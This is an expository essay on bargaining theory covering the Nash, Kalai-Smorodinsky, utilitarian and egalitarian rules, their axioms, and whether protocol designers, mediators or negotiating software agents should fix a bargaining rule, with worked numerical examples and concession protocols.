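# Fixing a bargaining rule in advance: protocol designers, mediators and agents that choose for themselves

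## Bargaining problems, bargaining rules and the moment a rule is chosen

Bargaining theory studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Examples include a buyer and a seller, a union and an employer, two states drafting a trade treaty, and two computer programs negotiating for different owners. The theory is part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. It took its modern form when the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), reduced such situations to a set of numbers and worked out which single agreement two rational people should expect to reach. Later writers started from other assumptions and reached other answers. Because these answers conflict, somebody has to choose between them, and economists and computer scientists disagree about who should choose and whether to do so before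 the parties meet.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible payoff pairs and the payoff each side gets if they make no deal. A payoff is a number for how much an agent (a person, a firm, a program) values an outcome. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. Each tariff rate gives one payoff pair. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, and the payoffs from that outcome are the disagreement point. A deal requires both sides to agree, so either side can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

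The payoffs are utilities of the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of the two, and agents can agree on a lottery between deals, so the set of payoff pairs is convex (it has no dents). The scale is arbitrary, because doubling all of one agent's payoffs describes the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

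A deal is Pareto-optimal when no change would help one side without hurting the other. In the accession talks, every membership deal is Pareto-optimal, whatever its tariff rate, because changing the rate helps one side at the other's expense. A coin toss between membership and failed talks is not Pareto-optimal, because both sides would rather have membership for certain.

In a numerical example, Agent 1 and Agent 2 have a disagreement point of (0,0), with Agent 1's payoff written first. The best deals lie on two straight lines, one from (0,6) to (6,4) and the other from (6,4) to (12,0). Deals between those lines and the disagreement point are also possible, but wasteful. From (0,6) to (6,4), Agent 2 gives up one unit for every three that Agent 1 gains. From (6,4) to (12,0), Agent 2 gives up two units for every three. Every point on the two lines is Pareto-optimal, so agreeing to avoid waste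 rules out many bad deals but doesn't settle which point on the lines to choose.

The agents need some procedure to get from a problem to an outcome. A protocol is the set of public rules for an interaction, which specify the deals and moves the agents may make, in what order, and what follows from them. A strategy is an agent's complete plan for acting within a protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move.

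One of the simplest protocols for the problem above has each agent write down a demand without seeing the other's. If some possible deal gives both agents what they asked for, they get it. Otherwise they get (0,0). "Ask for 6" is a strategy for Agent 1 in this protocol.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Demands of 6 and 4 form one because, as long as Agent 2 asks for 4, Agent 1 can get at most 6, and asking for more leaves both with nothing. But demands of 4.5 and 4.5 are also an equilibrium, as is every other point on the two lines. No deal can satisfy demands of 12 and 6, yet they too are an equilibrium, because neither agent can get anything by changing its demand alone. Knowing that rational agents will end up in an equilibrium therefore tells us very little about what they will demand here.

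An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in Baumann (2022), *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal, since both players would get more if both cooperated.

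### Four rules, four deals

A bargaining rule is a function that picks one deal for each bargaining problem. Much of the literature calls this a "bargaining solution". Four rules come up very often.

The utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest sum of payoffs. At the three corners of the example the sums are 6, 10 and 12, so it picks (12,0), and Agent 2 gets no more than it would if talks failed. As Kıbrıs points out, the rule also ignores the disagreement point. If Agent 2 could get 1 by walking away, the rule would still pick (12,0), and Agent 2 would reject the deal. The usual fix is to consider only deals that give both agents more than they would get from disagreement.

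The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. Here that is (6,4), with a product of 24, compared with 18 at (9,2) and 15 at (3,5). Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The ball goes to Jack even though it is worth 2 units to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Leaving it with Bill would raise the sum of the gains from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

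*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a different rule. It starts from the best payoff each agent could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would. In the example, these payoffs are 12 and 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then gives both agents the same fraction of their best payoff, with that fraction as large as possible. Here it is four sevenths, so the agents get about (6.86, 3.43).

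The egalitarian rule gives both agents the same gain over disagreement, and as much of it as possible. Here that is (4.5, 4.5).

| Rule | Deal it picks | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest sum) | (12, 0) | 1st | 4th |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (equal fractions of each side's best) | (6.86, 3.43) | 2nd | 3rd |
| Nash (largest product) | (6, 4) | 3rd | 2nd |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | (4.5, 4.5) | 4th | 1st |

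The two agents rank the rules in opposite orders. This would happen with any numbers, because switching from one Pareto-optimal deal to a different one makes one agent better off and the other worse off.

Two agents who both sincerely try to be fair can still end up with nothing. Baumann gives the case of one side that considers the Nash rule fair and another that favors the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the demand protocol, if Agent 1 asks for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 6.86 and Agent 2 asks for its Nash share of 4, the demands are incompatible and both get zero. If they swap rules and ask for 6 and 3.43, they reach a deal but waste some of what they could have shared.

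Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trace disagreement between bargaining principles to asymmetric problems. In a symmetric problem, every deal (a,b) has a mirror image (b,a), so an even split, by coin toss if necessary, is compatible with any impartial principle. The example above is asymmetric, and reasonable principles lead to different deals.

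### The axioms, and the one that divides Nash from Kalai and Smorodinsky

The standard way to argue for a bargaining rule is to list properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and prove that only one rule has them all. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules share three axioms. Both always pick a Pareto-optimal deal. Both are symmetric, meaning that they give equal payoffs whenever the problem looks the same from either side. Both are also scale invariant, meaning that changing the units of one agent's payoffs never changes the deal.

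The utilitarian and egalitarian rules fail scale invariance. Doubling all of Agent 2's payoffs moves the corners of the example to (0,12), (6,8) and (12,0). Neither agent's preferences have changed, but the utilitarian rule now picks the middle corner, which is the deal the Nash rule picked before the doubling, and the egalitarian rule now picks the deal that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picked. Anyone who uses the utilitarian or egalitarian rule has to believe that a unit of payoff means the same to both agents, and has to know how to measure it. Some people do believe this about fairness, so failing the axiom does not refute these rules, but it makes them harder to apply between strangers.

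Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky differ on the fourth axiom. Nash required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if some deals drop out and the chosen deal is still available, the choice stays the same. He reasoned that two people who would settle on a deal with many options open should also be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the options they would reject.

With this axiom the proof is short, and the example can illustrate it. Scale invariance lets us divide Agent 1's payoffs by 6 and Agent 2's by 4. The deal (6,4) becomes (1,1), and no deal's payoffs now add up to more than 2. We then enlarge the problem to the triangle of all non-negative payoffs that add up to 2 or less. The triangle is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must pick (1,1). When we remove the added deals, (1,1) is still available, so the axiom requires the rule to pick it again,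 which means picking (6,4) in the original units.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up worse off when the set of deals grows and the other side's best payoff stays the same. Their proof works in the opposite direction, from a smaller problem to a larger one. They rescale the payoffs so that each agent's best is 1, which makes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal (4/7, 4/7). They then keep only that deal, the two extremes (1,0) and (0,1), the disagreement point and the lotteries between them. This smaller problem is symmetric, so the rule must pick (4/7, 4/7). When the missing deals are added back, neither agent may get less than 4/7, and no deal gives one agent more without giving the other less, so the rule must still pick (4/7, 4/7).

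Each rule breaks the other's axiom. Suppose a new deal worth (9, 3.5) becomes possible in the example, along with lotteries that include it. All the earlier deals remain available, and the agents' best payoffs are still 12 and 6. The Nash rule moves from (6, 4) to (9, 3.5), so Agent 2 loses half a unit because the opportunities improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both agents gain, and end up with about (7.71, 3.86). Now suppose instead that every deal giving Agent 1 more than 9 is removed from the original problem. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice of (6.86, 3.43) is still available, and the rule would not have chosen any of the removed deals. But it now selects (6, 4), which is worse for Agent 1, because Agent 1's best payoff has fallen from 12 to 9.

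Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that no rule that keeps the three shared axioms can satisfy both independence and monotonicity. The egalitarian rule satisfies both but gives up scale invariance. Which axiom to give up seems to depend on how the parties expect their options to change. If options tend to disappear during talks, independence saves the parties from reopening a settled deal. If they expect to discover new options, a rule that can leave an agent worse off for finding one seems like a bad idea.

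### A prediction or a prescription

Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. The predictive reading treats a rule as a description of the deal that bargainers will reach, to be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. On the prescriptive reading, a rule is advice of the kind an arbitrator gives, and the test is whether its deals are good. The same axiom can serve both readings. A forecaster expects Pareto-optimal deals because rational people will not stop while both can still gain, and an arbitrator wants them because leaving those gains unused helps nobody. Symmetry likewise represents equal bargaining skill on the predictive reading and impartiality on the prescriptive one.

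Nash leaned towards treating his solution as a prediction. He wrote of "rational expectations of gain", though he also called the resulting agreements "fair bargains". He assumed that the two people are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. Kalai and Smorodinsky also say that their axioms "describe the behavior of players".

Attitudes to risk show why it matters whether a rule is used to forecast an agreement or to arbitrate one. In one version of the accession example, Kıbrıs makes the candidate country, which wants a high tariff, more afraid of risk than the Union. The tariff then falls from one half to one third under the Nash rule, and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. This is believable as a forecast, since a party that fears failed talks will concede more. It is much harder to defend as an arbitrator's ruling, because fear of risk is not an obvious reason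 to give a party less.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, raise a different problem: an arbitrator who picks the best option from a ranking that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms cannot be following either rule. When a single prize can go to one of two people, for payoffs of (1,0) or (0,1), both rules pick (0.5, 0.5), which a coin toss delivers. The arbitrator must therefore rank the coin toss strictly above giving the prize to either person, but under those axioms a lottery can never rank above all of its possible outcomes. Peitler and Schlag propose instead to divide each agent's gain by the best gain open to it and add the results. In the running example, that happens to give (6,4) again. Their argument against the two rules is valid, but someone who thinks that tossing a coin for the prize is fairer than handing it over has a reason to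 keep the rule and drop the axiom that rules this out.

Models of the negotiation itself also support the predictive reading. In one such protocol, the agents take turns making offers, and delay leaves them worse off. Kıbrıs reports Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's result that the equilibrium approaches the deal the Nash rule picks as the agents become more patient. But this result depends on the protocol, and in 1984 Hervé Moulin constructed another protocol whose equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. Whoever sets the protocol therefore has considerable influence over which rule predicts the outcome.

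### Design time and run time

That influence exists only at design time, the period before the agents are built or meet, when someone can still set the protocol. People then choose a rule for a whole family of problems, most of which they have not seen. Run time is when the agents meet and face an actual bargaining problem. Agent 1 can then see from the table above that the choice between the utilitarian and the egalitarian rule is worth 7.5 units to it.

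Societies agree on some rules ahead of time, such as traffic laws, while other conventions, such as software standards, emerge long before any official regulation (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997). Their paper, *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, lists three obstacles to settling every rule in advance: the designers may not know what the society will be like, the society may change, and working out all the rules may take too much computation.

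The literature contains three views of where a bargaining rule should come from. In the first, a protocol designer, such as a committee of manufacturers, fixes the rule at design time and publishes a recommended strategy with it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein take this view and ask that the recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so that no manufacturer gains by building an agent that deviates while the others comply.

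On the second view, the agents settle on a rule themselves at run time. Stastny and colleagues study agents trained separately by different owners, and propose agents that can switch fairness principles when they notice that their counterpart follows a different one.

On the third, the choice goes through a mediator, a trusted person or program that can collect reports from the players and recommend actions to them, or play for those who let it choose their moves. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), for example, a mediator conducts the bargaining and announces the deal.

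## Fixing the rule and the strategy before the agents are built

The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein make the fullest case for choosing a bargaining rule at design time. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, they imagine a standards committee where designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony decide how their companies' pocket computers will arrange meetings for their owners. One designer likes a protocol that reaches agreement very fast, though the agreements probably won't be optimal. The designer from IBM cares most that no agent can manipulate another. A third wants the average payoff to be as high as possible. The researchers at the meeting prove which properties each protocol has and leave the decision to the companies.

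Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, divide the committee's work into three steps. The companies first define the domain, which covers the goals their agents can have, the actions they can take, and the cost of each action. Then the companies agree on a protocol. Finally, somebody proposes a strategy to go with it. Each company can still program its agents differently, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein doubt that forcing companies to use the strategy would work. They offer it "as a service". If a proof shows that a company cannot do better with another strategy while its rivals use this one, the company has no reason to write its own.

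Without a standard, every company has to wonder whether a rival will build a deceptive agent and whether to build one itself. A good public strategy makes that effort pointless. Fixing a strategy in advance also suits computers better than people, because a program already specifies an answer to every possible offer, which few people plan before a negotiation starts.

### Agents with one designer and agents with many

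A company that builds every agent in a system doesn't need a bargaining rule or strategy, because it can decide what is good for the whole system and program the agents to do it. Researchers in the 1990s called work on such systems "distributed problem solving". They used "multi-agent systems" for the harder case, in which the agents come from different designers and nobody can set all their preferences at design time.

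Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents. Designers work these laws out in advance so that the agents rarely get into conflicts that they would have to resolve by planning or negotiating at run time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also want to move work from run time to design time, but they object that agents obey social laws only because somebody built them to, whether or not obeying benefits them.

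In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, a law that tells both players to cooperate gives them 3 each. A company that owns both players can build this law into them. Two rival companies can't rely on it, because either would get 4 by building an agent that defects while the other cooperates. By contrast, a driver who alone breaks a law to drive on the right will probably crash. Rivals can only use laws that are self-enforcing, meaning that no player gains by disobeying as long as the others obey.

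This requirement rules out some outcomes that everyone would like, including mutual cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid part of this problem by assuming that deals are binding. Their agents negotiate first and then carry out the agreed plan, and an outside authority can punish any agent that departs from it. Two players who can sign a binding deal to cooperate are no longer tempted to defect. But the agents still have to agree on a deal, and nobody can force a company to build an agent that negotiates in the recommended way.

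### What the companies compare

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five attributes by which a committee might judge a protocol.

- **Efficiency:** The agents should reach a Pareto-optimal deal. A high total payoff is a secondary aim, because a self-interested agent won't accept less for itself to raise the total.
- **Stability:** No designer should gain by departing from the recommended strategy.
- **Simplicity:** Negotiating should take little computation and few messages.
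- **Distribution:** The protocol should not need a central decision maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring everything down if it failed.
- **Symmetry:** The protocol should not favor an agent for an irrelevant reason, such as who manufactured it.

A small change in a protocol can affect several of these at once. In an example from Rosenschein and Zlotkin, a customer dials a long-distance number and the telephone collects a price per minute from each carrier. MCI can afford to carry the call for 18 cents, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, MCI has a reason to bid more than 18. If it expects its rivals to go no lower than 22, it may bid 21 and lose the call to AT&T, even though MCI is the cheapest carrier. All three companies will also pay programmers to predict each other's bids.

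Now suppose the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. MCI bids 18 and gets 20. By bidding higher, MCI could lose the call but could never raise the price it receives, and by bidding lower, it could only win additional calls that it would carry at a loss. Honest bidding is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other carriers do. The new protocol is stable, simple and efficient, though the customer pays 2 cents a minute more than MCI's minimum.

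Sometimes the companies must choose between a higher total payoff and a more equal split. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mention one protocol that maximizes the total payoff but may leave one agent very badly off, and another that keeps the agents' payoffs close together while everyone does a little worse. In the running example, the utilitarian rule's (12,0) and the egalitarian rule's (4.5, 4.5) present much the same choice. Mathematics can establish what outcome each protocol produces, but the companies have to decide which outcome they want. For their own protocols, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the Nash rule, whose outcome they consider reasonable.

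### One good equilibrium is enough

The telephone example comes from mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce an outcome the designer wants. The designer usually publishes the rules and then cannot control how people play. If the game has several equilibria, the players may end up in a bad one, so the designer looks for a game with a unique equilibrium or, better, a dominant strategy.

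Zlotkin and Rosenschein need neither. Their committee publishes a strategy along with the protocol, so everybody knows which equilibrium the agents will play. One good equilibrium is therefore enough, however many bad ones the game has.

This makes even the demand protocol from the previous section usable, despite its many equilibria. A committee can keep the protocol and add an instruction for each agent to work out the deal that the Nash rule picks and ask for its share. Agent 1 asks for 6, Agent 2 asks for 4, and neither company gains by programming its agent differently. Zlotkin and Rosenschein expect that relaxing the usual requirement will let designers reach some goals that they couldn't reach otherwise.

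The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds only while the rivals comply. Suppose a company with a large share of the market instead ships an agent that always demands 9 when it is in Agent 1's position, and makes this widely known. Rivals who keep asking for 4 get nothing from that agent, while rivals who ask for 2 get 2. If they adapt, the company has replaced the recommended equilibrium with one it prefers. A dominant strategy would prevent this, because the rivals would have no reason to adapt. With only a Nash equilibrium, the danger depends on how the protocol handles a stubborn agent.

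### The monotonic concession protocol

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, introduced a protocol that resembles ordinary haggling. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives the exact rules. In every round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, an agent can either repeat its last proposal or concede by replacing it with a deal the other agent likes better. The talks succeed as soon as one agent proposes a deal that the other likes at least as much as its own current proposal. If both agents do this in the same round, a coin toss decides between the two proposals. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail. The talks must end because there are finitely many deals and neither agent can take back a concession.

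The protocol doesn't determine who should concede, so the committee needs a strategy to recommend. The usual one comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who compared what an agent would lose by giving in with what it would lose if the talks failed. When disagreement is worth zero to both agents, an agent's willingness to risk failure is

(payoff from its own proposal − payoff from the other's proposal) ÷ payoff from its own proposal.

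A value close to 1 means that giving in would be almost as bad as failing to agree, so the agent has little to lose by holding out. The agent with the lower value concedes enough that the other agent must make the next concession. If the values are equal, both concede.

To keep the example short, suppose that only five deals are possible: (0,6), (3,5), (6,4), (9,2) and (12,0). Each agent starts with its favorite.

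| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Agent 1's risk value | Agent 2's risk value | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 0) | (0, 6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| 2 | (9, 2) | (3, 5) | 0.67 | 0.60 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | (9, 2) | (6, 4) | 0.33 | 0.50 | Agent 1 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | | | Nobody: they agree |

In the second round, Agent 1 would lose 6 of its 9 units by accepting (3,5), and Agent 2 would lose 3 of its 5 by accepting (9,2). Agent 2 would lose the smaller share, so it moves to (6,4). Now Agent 1 would lose only a third of its payoff by accepting the other's offer, while Agent 2 would lose half, so Agent 1 accepts (6,4).

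That is the deal the Nash rule picks, because the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of payoffs always concedes. Let Agent 1's proposal be worth a₁ to Agent 1 and a₂ to Agent 2, and let Agent 2's proposal be worth b₁ and b₂. The risk values are then 1 − b₁/a₁ for Agent 1 and 1 − a₂/b₂ for Agent 2, and the agent with the lower value concedes. Agent 1's value is lower exactly when b₁/a₁ is greater than a₂/b₂, or equivalently when b₁b₂ is greater than a₁a₂. In the second round, the product was 18 for Agent 1's proposal and 15 for Agent 2's, so Agent 2 conceded.

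The game theorist John Harsanyi gave a reason why rational bargainers might behave like this. Suppose Agent 1 must either accept (3,5) or insist on (9,2), and believes Agent 2 will refuse (9,2) with probability p. Accepting gives Agent 1 a certain 3, while insisting gives it 9 with probability 1 − p, which is better on average as long as p is below two thirds. An agent's risk value is therefore the highest chance of refusal at which insisting is still worthwhile. Agent 2's risk value is lower, at three fifths, and Harsanyi adds assumptions about symmetry and monotonicity to conclude that Agent 2 should give way. Endriss points out that the argument leaves out the case in which both agents accept each other's proposal and toss a coin. Including that case makes the calculation longer but leads to the same rule.

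A standards committee only needs to know whether Zeuthen's strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so it can ignore this explanation based on risk. The strategy is very nearly a Nash equilibrium.

### The last step, and two repairs

The trouble comes when one more concession would end the talks and the two risk values are equal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe two postmen who each have letters for the same two mailboxes, one near the post office and one far away. Say the round trip is 1 unit long to the near mailbox and 2 units to the far one. A postman who delivers everything alone walks 3 units. If they divide the work, the one who goes to the near mailbox saves 2 units and the other saves 1, so each proposes to take the near one.

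Both risk values are 0.5, so Zeuthen's strategy has both postmen concede. Each now offers to walk to the far mailbox, and a coin toss decides between the offers, so each saves 1.5 on average. But a postman who expects the other to concede can do better by repeating his earlier offer, which saves him 2 for certain. If both repeat their earlier offers, the talks fail and neither saves anything.

One fix is to have each agent choose at random whether to concede at this point. With these numbers, in equilibrium, each postman refuses to concede one third of the time. The talks then fail in one case out of nine, and the average saving falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Endriss notes that this makes the strategy stable but less efficient.

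The other repair is to use a one-step protocol, in which each agent submits a single proposal and the one with the larger product of payoffs wins. A coin toss settles ties. Each agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes most among those with the largest product. Each postman again proposes to take the near mailbox, the products are equal, and the coin toss gives each an average saving of 1.5. A postman who proposed that the other deliver everything would lose, because that proposal's product is zero. This protocol is stable and efficient.

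The one-step protocol also deals much better with the stubborn agent. Suppose every deal on the two lines is available again and Agent 1 always proposes (9,2), which has a product of 18. Agent 2 can win with (3.9, 4.7), whose product is slightly larger, and Agent 1 then gets about 2 units less than if it had proposed (6,4). Under the concession protocol, if Agent 2 knows that Agent 1 will never move from (9,2), it does best to give in and take its 2 units. A committee worried about powerful companies therefore has a good reason to prefer the one-step protocol. Endriss also considers it better for two agents but keeps studying concessions because they resemble natural negotiation, which seems to matter more for people than for programs.

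Both protocols require the agents to know each other's payoffs. An agent that can conceal its wishes may be able to change which deal has the largest product.

Researchers since then have worked more on strategies than on protocols. According to *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025), most studies of negotiation without a mediator assume a simple protocol in which agents alternate offers, and look for good strategies for it. A yearly competition that began in 2010 has helped produce hundreds of strategies, but no guarantees about how well they perform. The protocol also rewards agents for wasting time, and in some evaluations more than 75 percent of the offers were repeats.

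Mohammad wants researchers to move the intelligence out of the strategy and into the protocol, as the second-price auction does, and sketches an example. An agent in this protocol may keep making new offers, but once it repeats an offer, it must keep repeating that offer forever. The agents reach a deal only when every agent has both offered and accepted it. Mohammad describes an equilibrium strategy for this protocol that always finds a Pareto-optimal deal in a large class of problems, even though the agents don't know each other's preferences.

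### Whether companies agree more easily in advance

The committee still has to pick a bargaining rule, and the companies could disagree about it just as their agents would at run time. The hope is that the companies will disagree less because they don't yet know which side their agents will be on.

In the simplest case, two companies each expect their agents to be in Agent 1's position half the time. Each company then values a rule at the average of the two agents' payoffs. The table compares this with a case in which one company's agents are in Agent 1's position 70 percent of the time and its rival's are there 30 percent.

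| Rule | Value to both companies at equal odds | Value to the 70 percent company | Value to the 30 percent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.14 | 5.83 | 4.46 |
| Nash | 5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Egalitarian | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With equal odds the conflict disappears, and both companies rank the four rules in the same order, with the utilitarian rule first. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato 2007) proves a general version of this. The people in Pivato's model choose one rule for a long series of unknown problems, and expect to be vendor or customer, landlord or tenant, employer or employee equally often. They all prefer the utilitarian rule, even if they disagree about which problems are likely to come up, because it gives the largest sum, and therefore the largest average, in every problem.

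Most companies are probably not in this position. A company that makes purchasing software, for example, will mostly face sellers. In the example above, both companies still favor the utilitarian rule as long as the split is more even than 60 to 40. Beyond that, the company that is usually in Agent 2's position prefers the Nash rule, and beyond 75 to 25 it prefers the egalitarian rule. Other bargaining problems would have different thresholds, but a company that always knows its side will argue for the same rule at design time as at run time.

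Even companies that agree on the utilitarian rule may find it hard to keep. The deal (12,0) gives Agent 2 nothing, so its company loses nothing in that encounter by having the agent demand more and hoping that the other side gives in.

The calculation also adds the payoffs from the two positions. This is harmless if each company counts its own profits, since a dollar earned as a buyer is worth as much to it as a dollar earned as a seller. But if the payoffs represent different users' preferences, which deal has the largest sum depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each user's payoffs.

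Pivato regards such comparisons between people as meaningless in the von Neumann-Morgenstern framework, and so also looks for the best rule among those that ignore the scale of the payoffs. That rule is relative utilitarianism, which maximizes the same sum of rescaled gains that Peitler and Schlag recommend. In the running example, it chooses (6,4), which is worth 5 at equal odds, less than the 5.14 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. This does not contradict Pivato's result, which is about the average over many problems and assumes that the scale of the payoffs varies at random, independently of the shape of the problem.

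### Agreement through axioms

Border and Segal (1997) give a different reason why people might agree on a rule. In *Preferences over Solutions to the Bargaining Problem*, they treat bargaining rules as things people can have preferences about and propose axioms that reasonable preferences would satisfy. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks the Nash rule first.

The key axiom concerns mixtures, in which the toss of a fair or biased coin decides which of two rules applies. If two rules are equally attractive, tossing a fair coin between them must be at least as good as tossing any biased one. Suppose someone finds "give Agent 1 everything" and "give Agent 2 everything" equally attractive. In the running example, a fair coin gives the agents 6 and 3 on average, and a coin that favors Agent 1 three to one gives them 9 and 1.5. The product of the averages is 18 with the fair coin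 and 13.5 with the biased one, so a person who judges rules by this product will prefer the fair coin.

Pivato instead studies an arbitrator for whom mixing two equally good rules produces another equally good rule, however biased the coin. Together with the assumption that giving everything to one agent is as bad as giving everything to the other, this leads to relative utilitarianism instead of the Nash rule. Border and Segal's working paper *Preferences Over Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1995) contains another set of axioms that leads to unanimity. Under these axioms, the best rule is a new one that they call the weighted linear solution.

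So people who accept the same axioms will agree on a rule, but a committee that can't agree on a rule may not agree on axioms either. It also matters whose preferences the axioms describe. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, reads Border and Segal's axioms as describing an arbitrator, who has no stake in the deal. Pivato doubts that bargainers themselves would regard everyone's dictatorship as equally bad, and remarks that even champions of democracy tend to consider their own dictatorship less evil than other people's. The companies have to accept much less under the equal-odds argument, because it appeals only to their interests. Where the odds are close to equal, it is the better reason to expect agreement.

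### One domain at a time

A rule that companies fix in advance may suit only the situations they had in mind. Rosenschein and Zlotkin make this limit part of their method, warning that a technique that works in one class of domains won't necessarily work in another. The simplest class is task-oriented domains, in which agents have separate jobs that they can exchange and no agent's work interferes with another's. The postmen are an example, since each can still deliver its own letters if they fail to agree.

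In many task-oriented domains, the choice of rule hardly matters because doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. One agent can then do everything without waste, and a lottery can decide which one. By changing the odds, the agents can divide the saving in any proportion without changing the total. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give an even split, and the utilitarian rule allows any split. The two postmen save 3 between them, so each gets 1.5. A committee for a domain like this can skip most of the debate about fairness.

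But this may no longer hold if the domain changes slightly. Suppose couriers, unlike postmen, don't have to return to their starting point. Two addresses lie one unit from the depot in opposite directions. A courier who visits one travels 1 unit, but one who visits both has to come back past the depot and travels 3. Giving all the work to one courier is now wasteful, so the committee can't simply reuse the argument it made for the postmen.

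Outside task-oriented domains, one agent's actions can help or hinder another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a couple who share a car. The husband's best plan would be to drive straight to work, but he drops his wife off at her work first, which makes his trip longer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein develop a single protocol for all encounters in a wide class of such domains, including encounters in which no outcome fulfills both agents' goals. Even then, the agents can sometimes cooperate part of the way.

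Designers who fix a protocol in advance therefore don't have to write a new one for every narrow case, but Mohammad thinks it "highly unlikely" that one protocol could achieve the best results in every negotiation. A more realistic goal is a collection of protocols, each with an equilibrium strategy for its own set of problems.

With such a collection, a standard can work for newcomers the committee never met, since a new company also does best to follow the strategy everyone else is using. Unforeseen problems are harder, because if two agents meet in a situation no committee classified, the proofs behind the recommended strategies may no longer hold, and the agents will have to find a rule themselves.

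## Letting the agents choose the rule when they meet

A standard helps only if the companies that build the agents know about it and adopt it. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that train and release negotiating agents without consulting each other. These companies may not learn of each other until their agents meet. Even companies that do consult each other have to guess which bargaining problems will come up, while the agents will see the actual deals. The companies may also sincerely disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues compare this to the disputes about fairness that have made it harder for countries to cooperate on climate policy.

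Ideas of fairness also tend to suit whoever puts them forward. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating for a small company with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and the two companies had to divide the saving. The large company wanted 80 percent, arguing that it cared much less about money and so needed more of it to gain as much as the small company. The small company replied that a firm that cared so little about money could easily give up 80 percent of the saving. The large company was appealing to equal gains and the small one to equal sacrifices, and Nalebuff finds it hard to justify preferring either principle.

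Two parties can even accept the same axioms and still disagree. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, but Abe wants only two thirds. If they apply Nash's axioms to their gains over having no deal, each gets half. If they apply the same axioms to what each gives up compared with their ideal outcome, Bea gets two thirds and Abe one third. So if Abe's agent measures gains and Bea's measures sacrifices, Abe's will claim half and Bea's two thirds, which add up to more than the whole serving.

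An agent that chooses its rule at run time can look at the problem and its counterpart before committing to one. The drawback is that the counterpart can do the same.

### Choosing a rule is another bargaining problem

In the running example, suppose each agent must use either the Nash rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to choose its demand in the demand protocol. Agent 1 prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky, which has it demand 6.86, and Agent 2 prefers Nash, which has it demand 4. If each insists on the rule it prefers, the demands are incompatible and both agents get 0, as before.

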